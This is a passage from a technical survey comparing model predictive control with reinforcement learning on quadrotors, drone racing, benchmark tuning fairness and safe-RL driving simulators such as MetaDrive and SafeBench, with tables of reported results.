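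So on this task the choice between GP-MPC and PPO with a safety layer mattered mainly during learning.

The two controllers differed more on the "impossible" tracking task, where the planar quadrotor's reference path leaves the permitted region. GP-MPC followed the path as far as the limits allowed and stayed within them, unlike a linear MPC with the overestimated parameters. PPO with a safety layer did not follow the path well or stay fully within the limits, possibly in part because the safety layer predicts only one step ahead.

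### A predictive controller that learns the parameters in flight

GP-MPC has since lost on these same plants to another model-based controller. Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, start from model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a form of MPC that replaces the usual solver with random sampling. At every control step, MPPI

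1. makes many candidate input sequences by adding random changes to its previous plan;
2. simulates each candidate with the model and calculates its cost J;
3. averages the candidates, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−J/β);
4. applies the first input of the averaged sequence.

The number β sets how strongly the average favours low-cost candidates. Suppose three candidates begin with thrusts of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.30 newtons and have costs of 1, 2 and 4. With β = 1, their weights are 71, 26 and 4 percent (rounded), and the controller applies the weighted average, 0.257 newtons. The method uses no derivatives, so the cost can jump suddenly, as when touching a wall adds a large penalty.

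Ordinary MPPI simulates its candidates with one set of parameters, while the parameter-robust version keeps a collection of guesses, each with its own mass and moment of inertia. After every control step, it moves the guesses towards values that fit the motion just observed, and a repulsion term keeps them from all converging on one value.

Estimating a physical parameter such as mass can be much faster than learning with a Gaussian process. If a thrust of 0.294 newtons accelerates a quadrotor upward at 1.09 metres per second squared, its mass must be 0.294/(9.8 + 1.09) = 0.027 kilograms, and that value is correct at every other thrust. A Gaussian process given the same measurement corrects the model only for similar thrusts.

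To check a plan, the controller draws ten guesses and simulates the plan with each. If the required safety probability is 90 percent, all ten simulated quadrotors must stay within the limits for the whole plan. The reasoning comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking. If the real quadrotor is one more draw from the same distribution, the chance that it comes closer to the limit than all ten simulated ones is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, which is below the 10 percent allowed.

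Vahs and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the guesses reflect the true uncertainty. It also requires the plan to be fixed before the ten draws, but their controller uses the same draws to choose the plan, which can make the true probability lower. As a further protection, the controller optimizes a second plan purely for distance from the limits and switches to it whenever the main plan fails the check.

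They tested it in 100 simulations per plant, each with three consecutive runs. The planar quadrotor had to follow a circle with a limit on its height. Its mass and moment of inertia varied by up to 50 percent either way, so the mass ranged from 13.5 to 40.5 grams. The cart had to reach a target exactly at the edge of the permitted track, with masses that varied by 10 percent.

| Controller | Cart-pole RMSE | Cart-pole runs within limits | Quadrotor RMSE | Quadrotor runs within limits |
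| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPPI with the true parameters | 0.56 | 100 of 100 | 0.15 | 100 of 100 |
| MPPI with the standard parameters | 1.37 | 64 | 0.16 | 10 |
| MPPI planning for the whole range, without learning | 5.57 | 100 | 0.41 | 74 |
| GP-MPC | 0.73 | 100 | 0.38 | 78 |
| Parameter-robust MPPI | 0.59 | 100 | 0.17 | 100 |

MPPI with the standard parameters had almost the lowest tracking error on the quadrotor but broke the height limit in 90 of 100 simulations. Planning for the whole range of masses without learning kept the cart-pole safe but made it very cautious. The same approach was unsafe on the quadrotor because the controller could not stabilize such a wide range of aircraft with one plan.

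Vahs and colleagues suspect that GP-MPC failed because the quadrotor flew a slightly different path on its second lap, where the Gaussian process had no data and reverted to the wrong model. The test also suited their method. The only errors were in parameters that appear in the equations of motion, so their method only had to estimate two numbers. It updated them at every control step, while GP-MPC updated its model only after each run because the regression was too slow to do at every step.

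The backup plan made little difference when the controller knew the limits in advance; the controller succeeded 97 times in 100 without it. When the simulation revealed each height limit only within 40 centimetres, the backup plan raised successes from 86 to 95. Each step took about 10 milliseconds to compute on a high-end graphics card, within the 20 milliseconds available at 50 hertz.

Vahs and colleagues then flew a 41-gram Crazyflie with a 23-gram weight hanging from a 52-centimetre cable. The controller had to follow a square path among three obstacles, given only that the cable was between 30 and 90 centimetres long. It began cautiously, and after one lap it was flying under one obstacle. After two laps it had learned enough about the cable to fly over another, and there were no collisions at any point.

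The real flights also revealed a source of error missing from the simulated tests. Air pushed down by the propellers damps the swinging of the weight. When the model ignored damping, the weight swung less than predicted, so the estimator overestimated the cable length. The drone stayed safe but never took the shortcuts. When the damping coefficients were estimated too, the estimated cable length was somewhat too short, which is dangerous because the weight could hit an obstacle it was predicted to clear. The true length was still within the range of the estimator's guesses, so the safety check could account for it.

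These flights tested only the new controller. The comparison with GP-MPC took place entirely in simulation, and no RL policy took part in either.

### Reinforcement learning wins a drone race

RL did take part in the experiments by Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*. The task was to fly a quadrotor through a series of gates as fast as possible. They compared three controllers, all based on the same simple rigid-body model:

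- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it moment by moment.
- Contouring control is a form of MPC that follows a path without a fixed timetable, trading progress along the path against distance from it.
- The RL policy trained in simulation with randomized thrust and drag. It had no reference path.

The policy's reward at each step was

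r = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ω‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its turning rate. The reward is therefore the distance gained towards the gate, minus a small penalty for spinning. A drone that flies straight at the gate at 20 metres per second gains 0.2 per step at 100 hertz. A collision costs 10, the same as ten metres of progress.

Song and colleagues tested each controller from 50 random starting positions in two simulators, one based on the simple model and one with detailed propeller aerodynamics. Both simulators delayed the system by 40 milliseconds, in which a drone at 80 kilometres per hour travels 89 centimetres. They then flew the real drone. Each entry gives the average lap time and the success rate:

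| Plant | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Detailed simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, both forms of model predictive control (MPC) were faster than reinforcement learning (RL) when they succeeded, but their speed depended on an accurate model. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, leaving none to correct errors, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

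MPC could fly this drone reliably at a lower speed. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit had completed every flight, at 6.12 seconds per lap. The RL policy was 13 percent faster but failed 15 percent of the time. That may be a good trade for a race, but an operator who had to avoid crashes would have been better off with the slower controller.

### Was it the algorithm or the objective?

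Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the RL policy's success. Perhaps RL is better at optimizing, or perhaps it optimizes something better.

To test the first explanation, they trained an RL policy to follow the precomputed trajectory, using the same quadratic cost as MPC. The policy followed it less accurately than MPC. Both controllers achieved the best lap time in the simple simulator, and both failed in the detailed one.

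Song and colleagues then kept the RL algorithm and changed the objective, without randomizing the physics for either policy. The policy trained to follow the trajectory failed in the detailed simulator, while the one rewarded for progress through the gates passed through them all. It also flew closer to the centres of the gates, which left more room for error. They conclude that the objective matters more than the optimizer. A controller that tracks a timed trajectory tries to catch up when it falls behind, even if the required manoeuvre is impossible, while a policy rewarded for progress can continue from wherever it is.

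The evidence supports that conclusion for this trajectory, but the trajectory was unusually fragile because it left no thrust in reserve. A reference trajectory planned with some reserve had already worked on the real drone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from following a reference at all and how much came from the lack of margin. It also didn't test the fourth combination, predictive control with the gate-progress objective, because the usual MPC solvers can't handle an objective that jumps whenever the target gate changes.

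Song and colleagues also flew an RL policy on a more powerful drone, with thrust up to 12 times its weight. It completed all 15 laps in five flights and reached 108 kilometres per hour, even with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. On another track, after ten minutes of training, the policy beat three professional pilots. It had a shorter reaction time than the pilots and near-perfect position measurements from a motion-capture system, which they did not have.

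### The replies from predictive control

MPC soon caught up on the same track. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the racing study, improved contouring control in three ways. They added a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate, with a terminal set that keeps a valid plan available. They also corrected the model with data from real flights and used an optimization algorithm to tune the controller over as many as 600 simulated flights of three laps each.

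| Controller on the real drone | Lap time | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contouring control, automatically tuned | 5.67 s | 59% |
| MPCC++, simple model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| MPCC++, corrected model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| RL | 5.35 s | 85% |

The RL results are identical to those Song and colleagues published earlier, so they probably come from the same flights. The difference of 0.03 seconds between RL and MPCC++ is far smaller than the variation between laps. MPCC++ completed ten flights. If the RL policy's 85 percent success rate is per flight, the policy would also complete ten in a row about one time in five. If the rate is per lap, the policy would complete thirty laps without a failure less than 1 percent of the time, which would make the advantage of MPCC++ much more convincing.

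The tunnel seems to account for most of the improvement in reliability, since MPCC++ never crashed even with the uncorrected model. Krinner and colleagues prove that their controller always stays inside the tunnel, but the proof is for hard constraints. To compute inputs in time, they flew a version with soft ones, where the penalty at a distance h inside the wall is

log(1 + exp(−100h))

The penalty rises from 0.007 five centimetres inside the tunnel to 0.7 at the wall and 5 at five centimetres outside. The proof therefore does not guarantee the real drone's perfect record, which was observed in flights.

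MPCC++ took considerable engineering, including work to meet the solver's deadlines, compensate for delays and translate its outputs into commands for the drone. Tuning it took much longer than training an RL policy because thousands of copies of the solver could not run in parallel on a graphics processor. In flight, the controller ran on a computer on the ground.

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, tested the combination missing from the 2023 study, MPPI with a gate-progress objective. MPPI can optimize this objective because sampling needs no derivatives. They had to modify the objective because a plan can extend past the next gate, so the controller has to switch targets partway through, and the predicted moment of passing the gate could jump back and forth between control steps. They also added a penalty to keep the drone close to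 the gate centre, because otherwise the objective can draw it off course toward the following gate. In simulation and real flights, their controller matched or beat predictive controllers that follow a reference. Predictive control can therefore optimize progress directly, as RL does, but they did not race their controller against an RL policy.

Predictive controllers can also learn from their own laps. In *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC*, Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues (2025) store the states from every successful lap. The drone has already finished the course from each of these states, so the planner can use them as a terminal set and choose which to aim for based on how long the rest of the lap took. The method needs one successful lap to start. Starting from laps flown by an aggressively tuned MPCC++, it cut the lap time on a real drone by another 6 percent.

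Outside racing, RL's lead has also shrunk. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared RL with a classical geometric controller on a quadrotor, giving both equal tuning and information. RL corrected large initial errors better, but the geometric controller was more accurate once the quadrotor had settled.

### Which conditions favour each controller

Learning-based MPC has the clearest advantage when engineers know the equations, but some parameters are uncertain and the data must come from the real robot. With the hanging weight, for example, a few laps were enough to estimate the cable's parameters, and the controller could stay cautious until then. The advantage shrinks when the equations omit important physics, as they first did with the damping.

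A fast, reasonably accurate simulator favours RL, because the amount of data RL needs stops mattering. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes highly optimized systems that train a quadrotor policy within seconds. The simulator does not have to match the robot exactly if training covers a suitable range of simulator errors. This tolerance helps most in fast flight, where an accurate aerodynamic model is difficult to obtain (*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, 2025).

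A trained policy usually stays fixed once it is in use, and a racing policy often needs retraining for a new track. MPC can plan for a new goal immediately if its model is good enough and the solver finishes in time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that planning with a wrong model can make matters worse, because the optimizer may favour exactly those inputs whose benefits exist only in the model.

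MPC is better suited to hard limits. In MPCC++, an engineer can make the drone fly more cautiously by narrowing the tunnel, without retuning anything. The engineer would have to change the reward and retrain the RL policy in the 2023 study to get the same effect, with no guarantee of the resulting margin. However, that policy had only a collision penalty. None of these racing studies tested an RL policy with a cost budget or a safety filter, so they don't show how much such additions would reduce the difference in reliability.

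In 2023, RL had the advantage for objectives that are hard to express as a reference path. MPPI can now optimize some of these objectives, but it has to simulate hundreds or thousands of candidate control sequences at every step, so RL still has the advantage on robots with little onboard computing power.

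## How tuning and available information change the ranking of controllers

In the 2023 drone race, the RL policy flew the real drone without further adjustment, while contouring control, a form of MPC, needed a human expert to set its parameters at the track. Song and colleagues report that poor settings made the drone hit gates or fly slowly. The ranking therefore depended partly on the expert. Most comparisons between controllers have the same problem, because designers choose each controller's settings, model and available information.

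### Six conditions to hold equal

| Condition | How a difference can favour one side |
| --- | --- |
| Tuning effort | A well-tuned controller can beat a neglected one even if its method is worse. |
| Prior model | MPC gains from accurate equations, and RL gains from a training simulator that resembles the test plant. |
| Knowledge of the future reference | A controller that knows the path ahead can start a turn early. |
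| Control rate | Frequent corrections help, and simple controllers can run faster than MPC. |
| Computing time | A simulator that pauses while the controller computes hides the delay of a slow solver. |
| Objective | A controller that optimizes the measured quantity has an advantage over one that optimizes something else. |

Kunapuli and colleagues looked for such differences in earlier quadrotor research and found four RL studies that compared a policy with a geometric controller. As far as they could tell, none had optimized the geometric controller for the task's objective or tuned it on moving reference paths. Engineers often tune by hand near hover because bad settings on a fast path can wreck a drone.

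Access to future reference points greatly reduced both controllers' errors in simulations where a quadrotor had to keep the tip of a rigid arm on a moving target. When both controllers received the next ten points (0.2 seconds of the path), the position RMSE was 0.12 metres for RL and 0.14 metres for the geometric controller. Without those points, the errors were 0.41 and 0.32 metres. Giving the points to only one controller could make that controller look more than twice as accurate as the other.

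The training simulator mattered more for RL than for the geometric controller. On a quadrotor with motor lag and thrust limits, an RL policy trained without these effects had an error of 0.86 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for one trained with them. The geometric controller's error changed only from 0.23 to 0.18 metres.

### Twelve settings for each controller

Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, measured several of these effects in one simulation. Their quadrotor weighs 468 grams, moves in three dimensions and has motor lag, drag and limited thrust. The main comparison covers four controllers, all running at 50 hertz:

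- PID, which is the PD rule with an integral term;
- LQR, designed around hover;
- linear MPC, which plans 25 steps (half a second) ahead;
- sliding-mode control.

Sliding-mode control combines the position error e and its rate of change into one number, s = ė + Λe, and pushes s towards zero. Once s is zero, the position error shrinks at a rate set by Λ. The push is proportional to s when s is small and is capped at K, the switching gain.

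Each controller flew the same 50 random conditions for 20 seconds per flight. The true mass ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the value in the controllers' models, and the motors' thrust from 0.8 to 1.15 times. The reference was a figure eight, and a six-second push disturbed every flight. Because the conditions were paired, Dao and colleagues could compare two controllers condition by condition, which removes the variation between easy and hard flights.

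Every controller was first tested with fixed settings that had not been individually optimized. Each was then tuned by comparing 12 candidate settings, the fixed one and 11 others spread across a range. Each candidate was tested in two development episodes. The best three were tested in one more, and the one that scored best in that episode was used in the 50 test conditions. The score combined RMSE with a small penalty for jerky inputs and a large one for failure.

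The table gives the mean RMSE in metres. The last two columns come from a second study, which Dao and colleagues ran with 50 new conditions because they had seen the original conditions while developing the benchmark.

| Controller | Fixed settings | Best of 12 | Best of 12, fresh conditions | Best of 48, fresh conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LQR | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| PID | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.223 |
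| MPC | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.370 | 0.351 |
| Sliding-mode | 1.105 | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Tuning moved sliding-mode control from last place to first. The rest of the order barely changed. PID overtook LQR by about a centimetre, but on the fresh conditions the two were too close to separate with 12 candidates.

### The range of one gain

The fixed sliding-mode settings were too weak for this test. The vertical switching gain, which limits the extra upward acceleration the controller can request to correct a lasting height error, was 1.8 m/s². A quadrotor 25 percent heavier than the model needs about 2.5 m/s² extra to hover, so it would slowly sink. The sideways gain was 1.2 m/s², but the push accelerated a quadrotor of the standard mass by about 1.5 m/s².

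Tuning raised the vertical gain to 4.01, but Dao and colleagues had searched this gain between 1.5 and 4.5 while limiting every other parameter to between 0.6 and 1.8 times its fixed value. When they applied the same rule to the vertical gain, the tuned value was 2.89. Sliding-mode control still won clearly on the original conditions, with an error of 0.125 metres. On new conditions its error rose to 0.228 metres, nearly the same as PID's 0.231. Heavy quadrotors with weak motors probably account for the difference, since the worst combination in the test needs 5.5 metres per second squared of extra acceleration to hover.

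Testing the same number of candidates for each controller therefore did not make the tuning equal. Quadrupling that number changed each controller's error by at most two centimetres, while changing the range of one gain changed the sliding-mode controller's error by ten centimetres.

The ranking also reflects what each designer built into the controller. PID's integral term and sliding-mode control's switching term both counteract a steady push. The LQR and MPC versions had no equivalent, although engineers can add one. Dao and colleagues therefore describe their ranking as one of complete implementations. They also compromised by running every controller at 50 hertz, because real flight software often corrects the drone's tilt several hundred times per second.

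### Letting MPC see the path ahead

In the main comparison, MPC received only the current reference, like the other controllers. It treated the target as fixed for the next half second, so it kept planning to stop at the target's current position even though the target was moving.

Dao and colleagues also tested MPC with preview, which gives it the future reference for the whole plan. On a smooth four-second move between two points, preview cut the error from 16.9 centimetres to 0.3. On the fresh figure-eight conditions, it cut the tuned MPC's error from 0.370 metres to 0.268, which was still worse than PID and LQR. This may be because this MPC limits how much its input can change per step and so responds slowly to the push.

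Withholding the future path gives every controller the same information, but a main reason for choosing MPC is that it can use that path. Whether it is fair to provide the path depends on the application. A delivery drone's route is usually set in advance, while a drone following a person has no advance information about where the person will go. Comparisons could easily report results both with and without the path.

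### When the solver finds no plan

When an MPC solver finds no plan that meets the limits, or stops too early, the motors still need a command, so a fallback controller supplies one. Here the fallback was LQR with the same weights as the MPC.

The fallback acted in 9.6 percent of the tuned MPC's control steps on the original conditions, mostly because no plan met the limits. It also caused most of the jerkiness. On the fresh conditions, only 10 of the 50 flights used the fallback, but they raised the mean input variation to 194, compared with a median of 1.7. With preview, the fallback did not act in any of the 150 flights.

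The LQR command bypasses the tilt limit in the MPC problem, so a result labelled "MPC" can come partly from a controller that ignores a safety constraint.

Dao and colleagues compared this raw fallback with a projected one, which applies the closest command that respects the limits on thrust and on changes in the input. Each version of the controller flew once, with a 2.9-metre jump in the reference. With full motor power, all four versions with the raw fallback completed the flight and all four with the projected one failed. When the maximum thrust was only 1.1 times the drone's weight, every raw version failed and one projected version succeeded. Single runs this close to instability are weak evidence, but they suggest that no fallback suits every drone.

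Neither fallback guarantees recovery. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) describes a fallback designed to guarantee it for another type of multirotor. Like the MPSC filter, this fallback follows the last valid plan to a safe final state, where the drone starts an abort manoeuvre. A wrong model or a strong gust could still keep the drone from reaching that state.

### Commands that arrive late

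Dao and colleagues recorded how long MPC took to compute each command on a desktop computer and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. They then repeated the simulated flights with those delays. If a command took longer than one control step (20 milliseconds) to compute, it was lost and the drone kept using the previous one.

They tested four versions of MPC on the sudden jump, with full motor power and the raw fallback. All four had completed the flight when commands took effect instantly. The times below show when a run ended because the drone tilted more than 69 degrees or strayed more than 10 metres from its reference:

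| MPC version | Desktop | Raspberry Pi 5 | Raspberry Pi 5, at most 100 solver iterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | failed at 3.56 s | failed at 3.58 s | completed |
| With preview | failed at 2.88 s | failed at 2.88 s | completed |
| With a model of motor lag | completed | failed at 3.74–3.80 s | completed |
| With both | failed at 3.10 s | failed at 3.60–3.80 s | completed |

A typical computation took two or three milliseconds. The failures came from rare computations in which the solver used up to 4,000 iterations and took about a tenth of a second. In the basic version's desktop run, 13 late commands out of 178 were enough to cause a failure. The Raspberry Pi was only slightly slower than the desktop, so a faster processor alone would not have solved the problem.

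With the solver limited to 100 iterations, no computation took longer than 8 milliseconds, and each of the four versions completed all three of its runs. The fallback took over when the solver reached the limit without an acceptable plan. The limit did not reduce accuracy on this manoeuvre, though it might on others. With a limit of 400 iterations, the version with both additions completed only one of its three runs.

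These delays came from recordings, so they did not change when the simulated drone took a different path. The simulation also left out the other delays in a real control loop.

### What this means for comparing RL with MPC

The study took place entirely in simulation, with perfect sensor readings and no RL policy, so it can't show whether RL or MPC is better. But tuning each controller took only about nine minutes of simulated flight, which was enough to move one from last place to first. A paper that reports an RL policy beating an untuned MPC is therefore weak evidence for RL. Similarly, PPO with default settings is a poor test of what RL can do.

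The budgets differ far more in comparisons with RL. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policy for 200 million steps, equivalent to about 46 days of flight at 50 hertz, but parallel simulation let them finish in half an hour. The geometric controller had eight gains to tune, while the neural networks had about 276,000 parameters.

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) came closer to equal numbers of trials, with 40 tuning trials for MPC and 50 for each RL algorithm. On the cart-pole, however, each RL trial could use up to 100,000 steps, while each MPC trial needed only 12 short runs. RL also required training five more policies with the chosen settings, for 300,000 steps each with SAC or a million each with PPO. Tuning and training took about three hours for SAC.

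MPC had the lowest cost in four of the five tests, including one with the planar quadrotor. SAC won on a cart-pole whose track had friction and bumps that the MPC's model left out, with a cost of 96 against 104. SAC had trained with those forces, while the MPC had been tuned without them and had no way to learn them. On the quadrotor, MPC had the advantage of being tuned on the same cost used in the final test, while the RL algorithms trained on a modified reward that made learning more stable.

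Giving both sides the same number of simulated steps would also be unfair, because RL could hardly learn from nine minutes of flight, while 46 days of flight would be far more than is useful for tuning eight gains. A more useful comparison would show how each controller's error falls as its budget grows, as Dao and colleagues did with 12, 24 and 48 candidates. It should count data from the real robot separately.

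Ignoring computing time works against RL, because it hides the speed of a trained network.

### A reporting checklist

Dao and colleagues propose that quadrotor comparisons report:

- the tuning budget, search range and selection data for every controller;
- what each controller knows about the reference, including its future;
- completed and failed flights, with confidence intervals, before any accuracy figures;
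- the rule for accepting a solver's answer, and how often the fallback acts;
- how much the input that reaches the motors varies, including the distribution across flights;
- the fallback policy, and how it behaves when the motors have little thrust to spare;
- the distribution of computing times, and what happens when a command is late;
- the motor model in the simulated plant and in the controller's predictions.

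For RL, the list would also need the number of training steps and random seeds, the reward, and the range of any domain randomization. For safe control, it also needs the number of constraint violations. The list already includes failed flights, but in this study a drone could fly several metres off its path and still complete the flight.

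## Safety environments for autonomous driving

The safety of a driving manoeuvre depends partly on what other drivers decide to do in response. If a car edges into the next lane, the driver behind may brake or may speed up to close the gap. The quadrotor in the earlier tasks has to cope with gusts and an incorrect mass, but neither changes in response to its actions.

Driving also has rules that a fixed limit on the state can't express. Crossing a stop line at 5 metres per second is legal only if the light is green, and priority at a junction can depend on who arrived first.

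Most of the danger comes from rare events. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding et al., 2022) puts safety-critical situations at about one per 30,000 miles, or 1,000 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour. In a simulator that reproduced only ordinary traffic, nearly all the driving would be in situations that almost any policy can handle.

### Training on generated roads and recorded highways

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator that builds roads from randomly chosen blocks, such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions. It attaches each block to the existing road and checks for overlaps. If it finds one, it tries another block, and after too many failures it also removes the previous block. The other cars follow a rule that keeps them at a distance from the car in front. For safe RL, the simulator also scatters traffic cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles over the road.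 The generated scenes have no pedestrians or cyclists.

In *CommonRoad-RL*, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff use recorded traffic instead. They turned 16.5 hours of German highway traffic, filmed from drones, into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds each. In each scenario, they removed one randomly chosen car and gave the policy that car's starting state and destination.

| | MetaDrive, safety setting | CommonRoad-RL, highway tests |
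| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | 240 laser-like distances of up to 50 m; the car's own speed, steering and heading; the next checkpoints on the route | the car's own motion; lane and road edges; the goal; neighbouring cars |
| Action | steering, acceleration and braking | continuous control of a chosen vehicle model, or one of nine combinations of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) |
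| Reward | 1 per metre along the lane, a small bonus for speed, +10 for arriving, −5 for leaving the road | +50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, −20 for leaving the road, −10 for running out of time |
| Cost | 1 for each step in collision | none |
| End of episode | arrival, leaving the road or time limit | goal, collision, leaving the road or time limit |
| Other cars | keep their distance by rule | replay the recording |

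CommonRoad-RL has no separate cost, so only the reward discourages crashes, and a policy can maximise that reward while taking large risks. Suppose a policy can either wait until time runs out, for a reward of −10, or attempt a manoeuvre that reaches the goal (+50) with probability p and otherwise ends in a collision (−50). Ignoring discounting, the attempt has an expected reward of 50p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds −10 when p is above 0.4. The best policy would therefore attempt the manoeuvre even with a 59 percent chance of a collision.

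Wang and colleagues trained PPO policies that reached the goal in 40 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the settings. The choice of reward affected the results more than the type of action or the vehicle model. A more detailed reward, with extra terms for getting closer to the goal, keeping a safe distance and staying in the centre of the lane, gave clearly worse results than the four simple terms in the table, possibly because nobody had tuned its weights. Policies did somewhat better when the car was modelled as a point that could accelerate in any direction, but a real car might not be able to follow some of the resulting paths. Wang and colleagues did not test constrained RL.

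### What a limit on crashes changed

A crash ends the episode in MetaDrive's other tasks, but in the safety setting the car keeps driving and can incur several costs in one episode. Li and colleagues set the cost budget at 1 per episode and trained each method for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. Their two unconstrained RL methods subtracted the cost from the reward using a fixed weight. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian adjust that weight during training, and CPO includes the budget as a constraint in each policy update.

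The results below are for roads the policies had not trained on. The last column is the mean cost divided by the success rate, which is the number of collision steps per completed trip.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Trips completed | Cost per completed trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 327 | 3.38 | 80% | 4.2 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 197 | 3.33 | 21% | 16 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 324 | 1.90 | 71% | 2.7 |
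| PPO-Lagrangian | 270 | 1.82 | 48% | 3.8 |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% | 8.1 |
| Imitation of human drives | 102 | 1.00 | 1% | 100 |
| Offline RL on human drives | 156 | 6.82 | 11% | 62 |

The Lagrangian methods cut the cost by almost half. With SAC, the Lagrangian version earned only 1 percent less reward, but the share of completed trips fell from 80 to 71 percent. The reward barely changed because nearly all of it comes from distance driven, and arriving earns no more than driving another ten metres. SAC-Lagrangian's share of completed trips varied by about ten percentage points between seeds, so some of the drop may be due to chance. With PPO, the Lagrangian version was better on every measure, which suggests that the fixed penalty worked poorly with PPO.

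None of the RL methods met the budget of 1. SAC-Lagrangian satisfied its constraint during training, so part of the excess is a failure to generalize. In a separate experiment, PPO policies trained on a few maps had low cost on those maps and high cost on new ones, and training on more maps reduced the difference.

Imitation met the budget but completed only 1 percent of its trips. The budget is also a weak standard for driving, since it allows an average of one step of collision per trip.

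### Scenarios built to cause a crash

Xu and colleagues built SafeBench on CARLA, an open-source simulator with detailed streets and simulated cameras. They started from eight situations that the US road safety agency lists as common before crashes, among them a cyclist who appears from behind an obstacle, a car that runs a red light and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Each has ten routes. Four algorithms then searched for versions that make a driver crash:

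- Learning-to-collide uses RL to choose where the other road users start.
- AdvSim bends the paths of nearby vehicles, using the results so far to pick the next path to try.
- CARLA's own scenario generator builds scenes by rule and tries a grid of settings.
- Adversarial Trajectory Optimization also searches over paths, but only those that satisfy set constraints.

The searches produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran four RL policies through all of them and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four crashed. They scored the policies on ten metrics covering collisions, red lights, stop signs, leaving the road, progress along the route, smoothness and lane keeping. The overall score is a weighted sum between 0 and 1. Collisions have about half the weight, so a policy that crashed every time but was otherwise faultless would score about 0.5.

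All the policies had trained in ordinary traffic. Some received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, two speeds and a signal for a vehicle in front. Others also had an overhead map showing the surrounding vehicles.

| Policy | Score, ordinary traffic | Score, hostile traffic | Collision rate, hostile traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, four numbers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 78% |
| SAC, four numbers | 0.83 | 0.50 | 83% |
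| TD3, four numbers | 0.83 | 0.52 | 78% |
| PPO, four numbers | 0.82 | 0.62 | 60% |
| SAC, with map | 0.84 | 0.51 | 78% |
| PPO, with map | 0.73 | 0.69 | 42% |

SAC with the map had the best score in ordinary traffic but crashed in 78 percent of the hostile scenarios, so choosing a policy by its ordinary score would have meant choosing one of the more dangerous ones. PPO with the map scored worse in ordinary traffic but crashed about half as often as SAC in hostile traffic.

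The collision rates do not estimate how often these policies would crash on a road, because Xu and colleagues used the four policies without a map to select the scenarios. At least two of those four had already crashed in each scenario, so their average collision rate, which was 75 percent, could hardly have been below 50 percent.

The policies were also poorly equipped for emergencies. Their strongest braking command applied only three-eighths of CARLA's full braking strength. In training, the penalty was 1 point for a collision and 10 for exceeding the speed threshold. A policy that can detect only a vehicle in front has little warning of one coming from the side. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver. A car travelling at 9 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs almost seven metres to stop, so nobody could stop in time for a cyclist who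 appears five metres ahead. Xu and colleagues tested only RL policies, so the results don't show which scenarios a careful human or a rule-based planner would have survived.

The other metrics are also easy to misread. PPO without a map had the fewest collisions of the four policies but ran red lights most often, at a frequency of 0.29 compared with 0.09 for DDPG. Xu and colleagues see this as a conflict between safety and reaching the destination. A simpler cause may contribute. DDPG completed only 47 percent of its routes on average, compared with 75 percent for PPO, and a car that crashes or leaves the road early encounters fewer red lights.

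### One scene with a car that cannot react

Other researchers start from recordings of real streets. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 100,000 nine-second recordings. The first second provides the starting situation, and the policy drives for the remaining eight. Waymax runs on graphics processors and can test a policy on 44,000 scenes in less than two minutes. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 26,000 miles, which would include only about one safety-critical situation at the rate Xu and colleagues give.

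A recording shows how other road users behaved around a human driver. When a policy replaces that driver, the recorded behavior may no longer match how those road users would respond.

Suppose a human driver travelling at 9 metres per second signals to move into the left lane, where a second car is 10 metres behind and travelling at 15 metres per second. After the signal, the second car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, which slows it to 9 metres per second and leaves a gap of 4 metres. The human then changes lanes. Now a simulator replaces the human with a policy and replays the second car's recorded motion exactly.

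| What the policy does | Replayed second car | Second car with a real driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts in at once, without signalling | brakes anyway and ends up 4 m behind | brakes one second later and hits the policy's car at about 3.5 m/s |
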